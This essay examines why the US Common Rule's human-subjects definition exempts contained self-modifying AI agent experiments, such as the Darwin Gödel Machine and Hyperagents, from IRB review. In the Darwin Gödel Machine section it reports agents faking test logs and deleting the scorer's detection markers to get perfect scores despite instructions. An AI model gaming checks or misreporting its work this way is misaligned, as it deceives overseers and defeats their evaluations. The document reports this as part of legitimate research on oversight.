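# Why the Common Rule's definition of human subjects leaves autonomous AI experiments unreviewed

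## The Common Rule and the boards that apply it

The Common Rule is the US federal policy on research with human subjects. About twenty federal departments and agencies have adopted it, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has its version in the Code of Federal Regulations at 45 CFR 46, subpart A. The policy's central requirement is that a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve a covered study before it begins. The policy covers only research that involves a "human subject", a term with a fixed definition.

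That limit excludes a kind of experiment that has become common in artificial intelligence. Researchers build self-modifying agents, AI systems that change their own code, prompts, tools or weights and keep the changes that score better on a test. In a contained agent experiment, the agent runs in an isolated computing environment and has no contact with outside people or systems. Such a study usually has no human subject, so no board has to approve it.

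### From Tuskegee to the 2018 text

The rule came out of abuses by medical researchers, above all the syphilis study that the US Public Health Service ran at Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972. Its doctors followed several hundred poor Black men with syphilis and withheld treatment to watch the disease take its course. At Willowbrook, an institution in New York, researchers deliberately infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) quotes a passage from the *AMA Journal of Ethics* that names both cases among the abuses that prompted the federal regulations of the 1970s and 1980s. In both, the people harmed were mostly the people being studied, so a policy built around "the subject" suits such cases well.

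Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, two years after press reports ended the Tuskegee study. The act created a national commission on the protection of human subjects and made board review a condition of certain federal research funding. That year, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the predecessor of HHS, published its first regulations on protecting human subjects (Federal Register, 2017).

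The commission's best-known product is the Belmont Report of April 1979, which sets out three principles describing what an investigator owes to the people in a study. Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, which in practice means informed consent. Beneficence means keeping risks down and weighing them against the benefits. Justice means choosing subjects fairly, so that the poor or the institutionalized do not carry the burden for everyone else.

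HHS revised its regulations in the early 1980s, and in 1991, by the Federal Register's count, 15 departments and agencies adopted a shared text, which became known as the Common Rule. It remained almost unchanged for a quarter of a century. The agencies suggested revising it in 2011, formally proposed a revision in 2015, received more than 2,100 public comments and issued a final rule in January 2017. After some delays, the new text took effect on July 19, 2018, and compliance was generally required from January 21, 2019, according to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*.

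The revision added exemptions, let people give broad consent to future uses of their data and tissue, and ended yearly re-review for many low-risk studies. The proposals that drew the most comments concerned biospecimens such as leftover blood and tissue. One would have widened the definition of "human subject" to include biospecimens that nobody can trace to a person, but the agencies dropped it. The agencies therefore reconsidered the definition, but the dispute was about how far protections for people should extend to their tissue.

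The agencies revised the rule partly because growing computing power, mobile devices and very large datasets had created new ways to gather and combine information about people. Questions about AI have since kept the same focus on personal information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) raises two for policymakers: whether the rule protects people well enough when developers use their identifiable data to build AI applications, and whether AI now makes it too easy to identify the people in anonymous records. Both are reasonable concerns about data subjects, but they don't cover an experiment that studies only software.

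HHS may soon revise the Common Rule again. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists an update among its deregulatory actions. The update would clarify terminology, widen exemptions for some low-risk research and lighten review of trivial changes to a study. As of September 20, 2026, Gill was still waiting for the proposed text. HHS describes a plan to reduce review of research on people and does not mention extending the rule to new kinds of research.

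### What a board is and what it can do

An IRB is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, though an institution may also rely on another organization's board. The rule requires at least five members of varied backgrounds, including at least one with mainly scientific concerns, at least one with mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one with no tie to the institution, either personally or through immediate family. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

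A board's members must together know the law, professional standards and the institution's own commitments. A board that regularly reviews research on children, prisoners or other vulnerable groups must consider adding someone with experience with those groups. The membership rules do not require anyone who can judge whether a computing environment will contain an AI agent, though a board may invite such a person to advise without a vote.

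Within its jurisdiction a board has real power. It can approve a study, refuse it, or demand changes as the price of approval, and federally supported research that needs certification may not start until the agency has word that a board approved it. To approve, the board must find, among other things, that:

- the investigators have minimized the risks to subjects;
- the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge;
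- the selection of subjects is equitable;
- the investigators will seek informed consent, to the extent that the rule requires it.

The board can require researchers to give subjects extra information and can send someone to observe the consent process. It must also have procedures for promptly reporting serious noncompliance and unanticipated problems that put subjects or others at risk.

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) oversees the boards for research that HHS conducts or supports. It interprets and enforces HHS's version of the rule, and keeps the written assurances in which institutions promise to comply. It has recently been short-staffed. Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026) describes a loss of staff, including the director, after the layoffs and hiring freeze of spring 2025.

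The SACHRP in that title was the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, a panel of volunteer experts that dated from 2003. It drafted nonbinding recommendations on hard cases and sent them to HHS. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) lists the use of AI in human subjects research among the committee's recent topics. HHS terminated the committee effective March 31, 2025, according to the department's *SACHRP Committee* page. The federal government therefore lost its standing expert panel on the rule while new kinds of research are raising new questions about it. PRIM&R, a research-ethics association, maintains an archive of the committee's recommendations, which it introduces on its own *SACHRP Committee* page. The recommendations are still useful as the considered view of people who knew the rule well.

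### The order of questions for a new project

The five questions below determine whether a project needs board approval. HHS's *Lesson 2*, an OHRP training module, sets out the middle three and requires them to be asked in order. The first and last come from the Common Rule.

1. *Does the rule reach the project at all?* This depends mostly on whether a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates the work.
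2. *Is the activity research?* The rule has its own definition, which turns on systematic investigation and generalizable knowledge.
3. *Does the research involve a human subject?* Again the rule's definition governs, and it is narrower than "does this affect anybody?"
4. *Is the research exempt?* The rule lists eight categories of human subjects research that it frees from most of its requirements.
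5. *If it is not exempt, does it get expedited or full review?* In expedited review the chair, or one or more experienced members, can approve a study but cannot reject it. This route is open to minor changes in approved studies and to types of research on a published list, unless the reviewer finds more than minimal risk. "Minimal" here means no greater than the risks of daily life or of a routine examination. Everything else goes to a meeting with a majority of the members present, including a nonscientist, where approval takes a majority of those present.

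If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the Common Rule requires nothing further. Risk is not considered until the fourth question, so a project that fails the third is excluded before anyone has to ask how dangerous it is.

### "Exempt" is not the same as "not human subjects research"

These two labels apply at different steps and on different grounds. People often use them interchangeably because either one usually means no full board review.

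Exempt research still involves human subjects. Suppose a psychologist has adult volunteers play a brief, harmless online game and records their answers without names. The volunteers are human subjects under the rule, but the study can be exempt. One of the eight exempt categories covers brief, harmless "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand, as long as the study also meets one of a few conditions on how the investigator handles the data. The exemption lasts only while the study meets these requirements, so if the psychologist later adds something painful or distressing, the study may lose its exemption and need a board's approval. Some exemptions also require a "limited IRB review", in which a board checks certain safeguards, mostly for privacy.

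A study that uses only tissue from cadavers has no human subjects, because the definition requires a living individual. The study therefore needs no exemption, and the eight exemption categories and their conditions don't apply. A finding that a study has no human subjects is called a not-human-subjects determination.

The agencies drew up the newer exemptions "based on their risk profile", in the Federal Register's phrase, so an exemption reflects a judgment that research of that type is fairly safe for the people in it. A not-human-subjects determination involves no judgment about risk. A study of a spelling checker and a study of an agent that practises breaking into computers would both receive one, provided that neither obtained information about a living person in the ways the definition covers. Calling a contained agent experiment "exempt" is therefore a mistake that could mislead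 readers into thinking regulators had examined this class of work and found it low in risk.

### Who makes the determination

According to HHS, the IRB office or the wider human research protection program at the investigator's own institution normally decides whether a study is non-exempt human subjects research. This is a custom, as the Common Rule does not specify who may decide that a study is exempt.

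According to OHRP's list of frequently asked questions, which still cites the section numbers of the older rule, the regulations let investigators decide for themselves whether their research is exempt, as long as they decide correctly. OHRP nonetheless recommends against letting investigators decide alone, because they have an interest in the outcome and may not know the regulations well. It does accept some compromises. For example, an institution could write a checklist of simple yes-or-no questions and let the researcher start work as soon as the completed form is on file, before anyone has read it.

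When the agencies last revised the rule, their 2015 proposal would have required institutions to make exemption determinations in specified ways, and it promised a decision tool for doing so. Some commenters objected that the proposals as a whole gave investigators too much leeway to judge whether their own work was exempt or outside the rule. The final text left the requirement out.

OHRP's decision charts do not settle the question either. The first chart covers whether an activity is human subjects research under the regulation. HHS offers the charts to boards, institutions, investigators "and others", but says that they are generalizations and that final decisions should be based on the full regulatory text.

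Many universities are stricter than the rule. At Ohio State University, designated staff or IRB members decide whether a study is exempt. Investigators may not decide this themselves, and they cannot begin work with participants until they receive approval. The University of Virginia likewise tells investigators that they cannot "self-exempt" and must send an application to the IRB office.

But those policies concern exemption, and an investigator who applies for one already believes that the study has human subjects. The harder case is the investigator who never considers the question, because a review office can rule only on the projects that reach it. HHS does advise investigators to check their institution's policies even where the regulations do not apply, but a computer scientist testing whether an agent can improve its own code has no obvious reason to think of the ethics board. For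 many such experiments, the investigator presumably makes the determination tacitly, by not asking. Where a federal department is involved, its head has the final say on whether the Common Rule covers an activity, and must make that judgment consistently with the Belmont principles.

### The argument in premises

The case for the view that contained agent experiments need no IRB review is short:

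1. The Common Rule requires review only for research that involves human subjects.
2. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information in one of two ways: through intervention or interaction with that individual, or by obtaining, using or generating private information that can identify them.
3. In a contained agent experiment, the investigator obtains no such information about any living individual.
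4. Therefore a contained agent experiment involves no human subject.
5. Therefore the Common Rule does not require review of it.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion follows even if agent experiments are the most rigorous research. The first two premises paraphrase the regulation, so a critic who rejects them has to read the text differently or get it changed. A department head can also extend the rule's requirements to work that it does not otherwise cover.

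The third premise is a factual claim about each experiment, and it holds only while the experiment stays contained. It may be false if an agent emails a stranger to see how they respond or collects private records from a live system. The conclusion is only about the Common Rule, so an experiment that satisfies every premise can still be a bad idea or need permission under a university's own rules.

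## What counts as research, and why agent experiments qualify

The Common Rule's definition of research does not depend on the field, so it covers computer science as well as medicine and psychology. A published experiment on a self-modifying agent easily meets it. Being computer science therefore does not explain why agent experiments go unreviewed.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The agencies that adopted the Common Rule share one definition of research. In the Social Security Administration's *Definitions for purposes of this policy*, research is "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The rule does not define these phrases further, so readers must rely on their ordinary meaning and on guidance.

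In ordinary usage, a *systematic investigation* is an attempt to answer a question by a method chosen beforehand and applied consistently. A programmer who runs every version of an agent against the same tests and compares the results is probably conducting one, but a programmer who tinkers with the agent until it works is not.

The Common Rule's definition of research includes *research development, testing, and evaluation*, so building a software tool and measuring how well it performs can be part of a systematic investigation, even if the work is also engineering. Building and testing alone don't make a project research, though. A factory that tests every unit before shipping it is systematic, but it runs those tests only to check whether each unit works.

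The phrase *designed to develop or contribute* refers to the purpose of the work. An experiment that finds nothing is still research if its planners meant it to produce generalizable knowledge, and routine maintenance does not become research if it happens to lead to a discovery.

*Generalizable knowledge*, the hardest phrase to apply, roughly means conclusions that hold beyond the cases examined. The most useful guidance is a set of HHS answers about quality improvement in health care. They predate the 2018 text and are not binding, but the department says they still reflect its general thinking. In one example, a group of hospitals adopts a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors, then checks its charts to see whether errors fell. That is not research, because the hospitals want to know about their own performance. A project that introduces an untested treatment, partly to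 establish scientific evidence of whether it works, may well be research.

Whether a project is published does not determine whether it counts as research. According to HHS, people publish accounts of nonresearch activities because others may find them interesting, and a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it. NIH (2026) likewise tells its investigators that intending to publish a quality-improvement project does not by itself require them to seek review, as long as the publication makes clear what kind of project it was.

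### The four activities the rule leaves out

The 2018 revision kept the existing definition and added four activities that it deems not to be research, as Hooper Lundy's *Federal Agencies Issue Revised Common Rule* explains. They are:

- scholarly and journalistic work, such as biography and oral history, that focuses directly on the specific people it gathers information about;
- public health surveillance that a public health authority conducts or authorizes;
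- the collection and analysis of information by or for a criminal justice agency, under law or court order, solely for criminal justice purposes;
- authorized operational activities in support of intelligence, homeland security, defense or other national security missions.

None of the four exclusions from the Common Rule's definition of research mentions software, and the first three fit agent experiments poorly. The first covers scholarly and journalistic work about specific individuals, which a study of how an agent rewrites its code is not. The second and third might cover a health authority using an agent to spot outbreaks or a police force using one to sort evidence, but those would be ordinary work done with an agent rather than experiments on one.

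The national security exclusion could cover some agent work. If a military unit runs a self-modifying agent to defend its own networks, its department could reasonably call that an authorized operational activity. That label would be harder to justify for a university project funded by the same department to study how such agents improve, since the project's product is knowledge. But the rule lets each agency determine which of its activities qualify, so agencies may apply the exclusion broadly.

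### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A real experiment makes the definition easier to apply. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own program. It is named after computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the team used testing instead and, borrowing an idea from evolution, kept many variants of the agent.

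The experiment began with a single agent, which consisted of a language model and some Python code around it. The code gave the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model itself stayed fixed throughout, and only the surrounding code could change. Each round then went as follows:

1. *Choose a parent.* The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
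2. *Propose a change.* The parent analyzes the logs of its own past tests and proposes one feature to add.
3. *Write the change.* The parent implements the feature in its own codebase, which produces a new agent, the child.
4. *Test the child.* The child attempts 10 coding tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. Children that pass attempt more tasks, and the most promising attempt the most.
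5. *Archive or discard.* A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.

The next round can branch from any agent in the archive, so the agents form a family tree. This matters because some useful changes make an agent worse at first. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

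The team ran 80 rounds each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from software projects on GitHub, and Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages. The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all of Polyglot. The changes it made to itself included an editing tool that could replace part of a file instead of the whole, and a routine that tried a problem several times and chose the best attempt. One run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000 in model fees, according to The Decoder.

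Zhang and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the children never improved the process of changing them. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest working version. Both did worse than the full system. The team then tested the best agent from the SWE-bench run with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. The same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development, against 14.2% for the starting agent.

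The agents ran in isolated computing environments with time limits, restricted network access and no ability to alter the host machine. The isolation was not total, because the agents had to call language models hosted on the providers' servers. The team monitored changes to the code and reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior.

In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which collaborated on the project, describes an agent that cheated by faking a log to show that it had run its tests and passed them, when it had run nothing. The team then set up a separate experiment that rewarded agents for fixing this fault. Some did, but others received perfect scores by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect fake tool use, despite an explicit instruction not to. The researchers caught this because they had a record of every change. A notice with the released code warns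 that although overtly malicious behavior is highly unlikely, code written by the models "may still behave destructively".

The paper's ethics statement notes that the work involved no human subjects and that the team collected no personally identifiable information, and concludes that "IRB approval was therefore not required". Most of the authors work at Canadian institutions, so the American rule may not have bound them. But an American team would use the same reasoning, and the statement does not claim that the work was not research.

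### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wrote the procedure an agent used to diagnose its failures and choose its next change, and the agent could not alter it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. Its team comes from Meta and several universities, and Jenny Zhang of the University of British Columbia led both projects.

A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does tasks such as solving a coding problem, and the meta agent rewrites the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can rewrite itself, including how it decides what to rewrite. Its initial instruction was simply to modify any part of the codebase.

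The loop is otherwise much the same, and the paper gives the formula for choosing parents. Each agent in the archive gets a weight, and its chance of selection is its share of the total:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here *a* is the agent's score between 0 and 1, *m* is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and *n* is the number of working children the agent has. Suppose *m* is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 0.3 and has no children gets about 0.12. The weaker agent is therefore slightly more likely to be the next parent, which keeps the search from concentrating entirely on the current leaders.

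The team tested hyperagents on coding and on very different tasks. In one of the non-coding tasks, the agent read papers submitted to machine-learning conferences and predicted whether reviewers had accepted them. In another, it wrote the reward function (the scoring formula used in training) for a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the scores of the first and best agents in both experiments. The hyperagent scores are medians over five runs.

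| System | Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Hyperagents | Predicting paper acceptance | 0.0% | 71.0% |
| Hyperagents | Robot reward design (task score) | 0.060 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored zero at predicting acceptance because it did not give its answers in the required format, so some of the early gain came from learning that format. An existing hand-designed AI reviewer scored 63.0% on the same test.

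Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned anything general about improving. They took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a program that could grade solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The best graders reached a median score of 0.630, compared with 0.0 when the original, unimproved meta agent had the same 50 rounds. The team does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement, and progress leveled off within a few hundred rounds.

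The agents' code ran in Docker containers, a standard way to isolate a program from the rest of a machine, and had no general access to outside networks. The meta agents could not change the evaluator, the test data or the underlying language model. The main safety discussion covers these precautions and the risk that self-improving systems will come to change faster than people can audit them, but it does not address board review.

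### Applying the definition

Both experiments were systematic investigations. The researchers fixed the tasks and scoring in advance and ran controls. In the second experiment, they also repeated each run five times and tested the differences for statistical significance. The work consisted largely of development, testing and evaluation.

The experiments were also designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. If the researchers had only wanted a better coding agent, they would have had little reason to run versions they expected to do worse. They used controls to learn why the agents improved, and ran tests with new models and new subjects to see whether the improvements would hold elsewhere.

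Other researchers have also treated the results as general knowledge. The first paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, another self-modifying coding agent, chooses which branch to extend in a different way and outperformed earlier methods on the same two benchmarks. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), presents it as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places both of Zhang's systems in a line of work on open-ended search. The definition of research depends on design rather than influence, so this evidence isn't strictly necessary, but it would be odd to say that work received this way was never meant to generalize.

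The definition of research does not mention an investigator, although the definition of human subject does. It therefore gives no explicit support to the objection that these experiments don't qualify because an agent, rather than a person, did the investigating. In any case, people designed the experiments, chose the measures and drew the conclusions. They were studying the agent's rewriting of its own code.

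A more serious objection is that making an algorithm work is product development, and that checking it against data shows only that this product works. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), SACHRP, the former HHS advisory committee, responded to a version of this argument, which held that collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm is not designed to produce generalizable knowledge.

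SACHRP accepted the argument when the algorithm is meant only for the original dataset. When it is meant for a broader community or for data not yet collected, the committee compared the work to developing a diagnostic test, whose makers have to develop it on a sample of people and then claim that it works on others. The committee concluded that developing such an AI tool should have the same degree of regulatory oversight as developing a diagnostic device.

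This reasoning has a gap, because a tool that many people can use is not the same as generalizable knowledge. A company can sell a product everywhere without learning anything general. But validation does supply a general claim, that the tool's performance on the sample predicts its performance on new cases. Although SACHRP had data about people in mind, the argument applies quite well to agents, because developers build coding agents to solve problems beyond those in the benchmark.

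### Cases near the boundary

Suppose a software firm with no plan to publish lets an agent rewrite the code of its customer-service tool and keeps the changes that resolve more complaints. If the firm wants only to improve this tool for its present customers, the project resembles the hospitals checking their prescription errors and is probably not research. If instead the firm compares several methods of self-modification to learn which to use in all its future products, that looks like research even if it keeps the answer secret, because knowledge can be generalizable without being public. Under SACHRP's argument, even some of the first kind of work would count as research if the firm meant the tool for customers and complaints it had not yet seen. For many companies the distinction makes no practical difference, because the rule usually does not cover privately funded work.

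*A student builds a self-modifying agent for a class.* The rule's definition of human subject expressly covers an investigator ["whether professional or student"], so being a student does not take the work outside the rule. Whether the project is research depends on its purpose. Reproducing the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop to learn how it works is an exercise, however systematic, but setting out to discover whether the loop works with smaller models, and hoping to tell the field, is research. An exercise can also become research halfway through a semester, when the results turn out to be interesting.

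A laboratory might run an internal safety evaluation and later turn it into a paper. If the staff only wanted to know whether one agent was safe enough to release, the evaluation was probably not research when they ran it, and a later decision to describe it in print does not change what they designed it to do. But papers usually need more than a description. If the staff run new comparisons, or reanalyze the old logs, to support a claim about agents in general, that new work is research. And if they meant from the start both to clear the product and to inform the field, the original evaluation was research too. HHS takes the same view of hospital projects that have both a practical and a research purpose.

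This last case gives investigators some room to describe their motives in whatever way suits them. However, their choice doesn't affect whether a board must review a contained agent experiment, because the Common Rule requires review of research only if it involves a human subject. SACHRP argued for treating the development of AI tools as research, but observed in the same document that much AI research would not involve human subjects.

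## What counts as a human subject, and why a contained agent experiment has none

Agent experiments are research, so what keeps them away from the boards is the definition of a human subject. The Social Security Administration's copy of the common text defines the term as "a living individual about whom an investigator (whether professional or student) conducting research" does at least one of two things:

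- obtains information or biospecimens through intervention or interaction with that person, and then uses, studies or analyzes them;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens.

Agent experiments rarely involve biospecimens, so only information matters here. The two ways of getting it are, for short, the contact route and the private-information route. A study has a human subject only if an investigator conducting research has information about a living individual and at least one of the routes applies.

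### The elements, applied to a contained experiment

The term *living individual* excludes the dead and, on an ordinary reading, companies and towns. The system studied in the Darwin Gödel Machine consisted of Python code and a language model. Neither is a living individual, so the experiment had no human subjects. The definition's other elements still matter because, once a person is involved, they determine whether that person counts as a human subject.

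*About whom* means the information must concern the person. If a researcher asks a manager how her firm approves software changes, the answer is about the firm, but if the researcher asks whether she feels her colleagues trust her, the answer is about her. The logs of a contained experiment are about what the agent did.

A contained experiment plainly meets only one element of the definition, *an investigator conducting research*. In guidance from 2018, HHS counts anyone involved in conducting the research as an investigator, but not someone who only supplies coded data, in which a number or symbol replaces each name. The people who design an agent experiment, run it and write it up all qualify.

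The contact route has two parts, getting the information and using it. "Intervention" covers physical procedures for gathering information, such as drawing blood, and manipulations of a person or the person's environment for research purposes. "Interaction" covers communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) points out that interaction is the easier condition to meet, and that "uses" is the broadest of the verbs that follow it. A drug trial meets the strictest version, since doctors give people a drug and analyze the effects. To meet the loosest version, a researcher only has to talk to people and use the resulting information about them in the research.

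This route does not require the information to be private or identifiable. An anonymous survey of students' political opinions counts, for example, according to *Artificial Intelligence & Human Subjects Research* (Pratt, 2025), a presentation from the IRB office at the University of California, San Diego. According to HHS, people also remain subjects if the investigator who questioned them removes identifying details before analyzing the answers, because that investigator might readily know who they were.

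If the agent were a person, a contained experiment would involve many interventions. The researchers set its tasks, limit its time, restrict its network access and decide which of its descendants to keep. These actions fall outside the "intervention or interaction" part of the Common Rule's definition only because the agent is not a living individual.

Under the private-information part of the definition, a researcher who reads hospital charts to learn why some patients stay longer has human subjects, even without contacting any of them. A contained agent experiment mostly produces test scores, code changes and logs of commands, and these contain no private information about a person unless someone put it into the experiment.

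### Could the agent itself be a subject?

The definition of a human subject covers only living human beings, not everything that can be harmed. The rule doesn't define "living" or "individual", so someone might stretch both words to fit a system that converses fluently, but the subject must still be human. A laboratory mouse is alive and can suffer, yet a different body, the institutional animal care and use committee, reviews experiments on mice. Someone who became convinced that an agent was conscious would have a reason to ask for a new rule, because the agent would not be a human subject under this one.

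The philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel call for new oversight of AI research in The Next Web's *Here’s why AI deserves the same rights as animals* (2019), an essay first published by Aeon. They argue that on some theories consciousness requires only a certain kind of well-organized information processing, and engineers may soon build systems that have it, while on other theories it requires something very like a mammal's brain. Since nobody knows which theories are right, they want committees of AI designers, consciousness scientists, ethicists and community members to review cutting-edge AI research, much as existing committees review work on animals and stem cells. They expected these committees to approve all the AI research of the time.

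*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) draws on the ethics of human and animal experiments, including the "three Rs" of animal research (replacement, reduction and refinement). An organization would consider whether a possibly conscious system could consent, and whether a simpler system would suffice. Reduction would be hard to apply to self-modifying agents, because the method depends on producing many variants and discarding the failures.

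In *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Gary Comstock, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, argues against extending that protection now to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He compares Claude with animals such as dogs and cows, which he calls "far-persons". They have a unified perspective, short spans of memory and anticipation, concepts, causal reasoning, and sentience. He credits Claude with all of these except sentience. In his view, pain is a signal about the state of a body that can be injured and destroyed, and Claude has no such body.

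Comstock calls this a considered hunch rather than a proof, and it is the weakest point in his argument. A reader who thinks the right information processing is enough for feeling will not accept that a body is necessary, and Comstock allows that the question is open. But this dispute is about what oversight ought to exist. On either view of machine sentience, software is not a "living individual" under the current rule.

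### What "about whom" requires

Many review offices explain this phrase with the example of someone who answers questions on behalf of an institution. In the University of Virginia's *Defining Human Subjects Research*, a researcher calls a school administrator to ask what the school's bullying policy is and how the school developed it. The administrator is only a "human source" until she provides personal information about her experience with the policy, which makes her a human subject. Saint Mary's College of California's *Human Subject Policy* makes the same point about a principal who explains how the school handles faculty grievances.

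Opinions are harder to classify. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS IRB Guidance Document About Whom Survey Interview* says that asking people for their opinions on topics other than individuals does not make a study human subjects research. On that view, a manager's opinion of her firm's software is not about her. But Pratt treats students' political opinions as information about the students. These positions are hard to reconcile, because an opinion about a tax is also a fact about the person who holds it. Pratt also leaves open the case of a survey that asks farm workers about the farm's antibiotic policies.

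The word "about" in the definition describes the information researchers collect, and the conclusion they draw from it can be as general as they like. Kaushik and colleagues observe that a study of a blood-pressure treatment aims at knowledge about everyone with the disease, yet each reading is still information about one patient. If a study were "about" only the people in whom the researchers had a particular interest, the definition, read strictly, would exclude far too much.

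Some boards don't use the phrase to exclude studies. Kaushik and colleagues contrast two sets of instructions, both archived in 2022. Whittier College told researchers that interviews about things, products or policies may fall outside the definition. Loyola University told researchers that a project is human subjects research if they will present or publish the data and their methods involve either interaction with participants or access to identifiable private information. Under Loyola's test, a published study that interviewed a manager about her firm's procedures would count.

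In 2022, SACHRP considered whether identifiable information must be "about" the individual it identifies. It imagined a researcher who studies human faces using photographs scraped from websites, with no wish to learn anything about the particular people in them. One could argue that the photographs are not "about" those people, and the committee noted that a similar argument could be made about laboratory data collected to establish normal ranges. It concluded that the regulatory language was not intended to raise this question, and that requiring an answer would needlessly complicate decisions about exemptions.

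SACHRP's position usefully stops researchers from excusing themselves by disclaiming any interest in the people whose records they use. But the words "about whom" come before both routes in the definition, so anyone who ignores them for one route has to explain why they are there. A more modest reading applies the words to both routes and gets nearly the same result, because private information that identifies a person, such as a medical record, is almost always about that person, and researchers would seldom need to check.

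The argument continued after SACHRP's recommendation. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), the record of a workshop, includes a scenario from Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech in which investigators remove the identifiers from identifiable information and feed it to an AI tool. She said they might argue that their study is not "about" any person, and she suspected that boards handle such cases inconsistently.

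Kaushik and colleagues disagree with SACHRP less than it seems, and a board could follow both. Kaushik and colleagues rely on the word "about" mainly for cases where an investigator gets information through contact with a person. Without that word, any useful conversation with a colleague would make the colleague a human subject. SACHRP set the word aside for identifiable information, where the requirements of privacy and identifiability already limit who counts as a subject.

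A contained agent experiment still has no human subjects, even under Loyola's broad test, because its researchers interview no participants and have no access to private information about anyone.

### People whose words are in the data

People, some of them still living, wrote much of the text that trained an agent's language model. People also wrote the GitHub problems on which the Darwin Gödel Machine's team tested its agents, and many of them are easy to identify. They are not human subjects, mainly because their reports are public.

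The rule gives two examples of private information. One is information about behavior in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. The other is information that people provide for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to be made public, such as a medical record. A bug report on a public website fits neither example because its author posted it for strangers to read.

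One task in the Hyperagents experiment was to predict whether reviewers had accepted a scientific paper. A dataset of submissions and decisions that a conference has published contains nothing private. But if the conference keeps rejected papers confidential, their authors provided them for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect them not to become public. A team that obtained those papers with the authors' names attached might have human subjects, even though the agent's task would be the same. The team could still argue that a rejection is about the paper rather than the author.

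SACHRP doubted that the distinction between public and private still works. People now have to share information online to take part in ordinary life, and social media companies invite them to build communities while collecting their data for commercial purposes. The committee recommended that the HHS Secretary consider a more nuanced definition. A bug report is easy to classify, but a post in an online support group for people with an illness is much harder, even if anyone can read it.

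Private information must also be identifiable, meaning that the investigator knows, or can readily find out, whose it is. Suppose a hospital replaces the names in its records with numbers, keeps the key that links them, and agrees not to give researchers the key while the patients are alive. According to HHS, researchers who reuse only those coded records, and have no other ready way to identify the patients, have no human subjects, even though the hospital can still identify the patients.

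That test depends on how hard it is to identify people, and computers keep making it easier. The rule requires the agencies to reexamine the meaning of "identifiable private information" within a year and at least every four years afterward. In 2022, SACHRP called the reexamination overdue. It warned that combining datasets can expose people whose names appear in none of them, and that researchers might infer so much that they create "virtual subjects", and studying these could differ little from studying identifiable records. At the OHRP workshop, Benjamin Silverman, who chairs an IRB at the hospital system Mass General Brigham, argued that identifiability is a continuum and that AI studies tend to fall in the middle.

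Some institutions have acted without waiting for the agencies. In August 2025 the University of Washington announced that it had revised its reading of "human subject" because AI might re-identify people. Some AI research on de-identified data now needs a board's approval, which it did not need before. The guidance covers studies that are led by investigators at the university's medical school and that enroll its patients or use its medical data.

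The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules, which can apply when the Common Rule does not. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence* (the title follows an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence") explains that FDA regulations do not distinguish between identifiable and de-identified data and treat the data itself as a human subject. If an agent rewrote its own code to get better at predicting disease from anonymous patient scans, the experiment might therefore need review even though it had no human subject under the Common Rule.

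### The exemption for reusing data

Suppose a team trains a coding agent on a company's customer emails that include the customers' names. The emails are private, the customers are identifiable, and much of the content is about them, so the study has human subjects. It may still be exempt under 46.104(d)(4), which covers "secondary research". HHS explains the term as the reuse of identifiable information collected for some other, primary activity.

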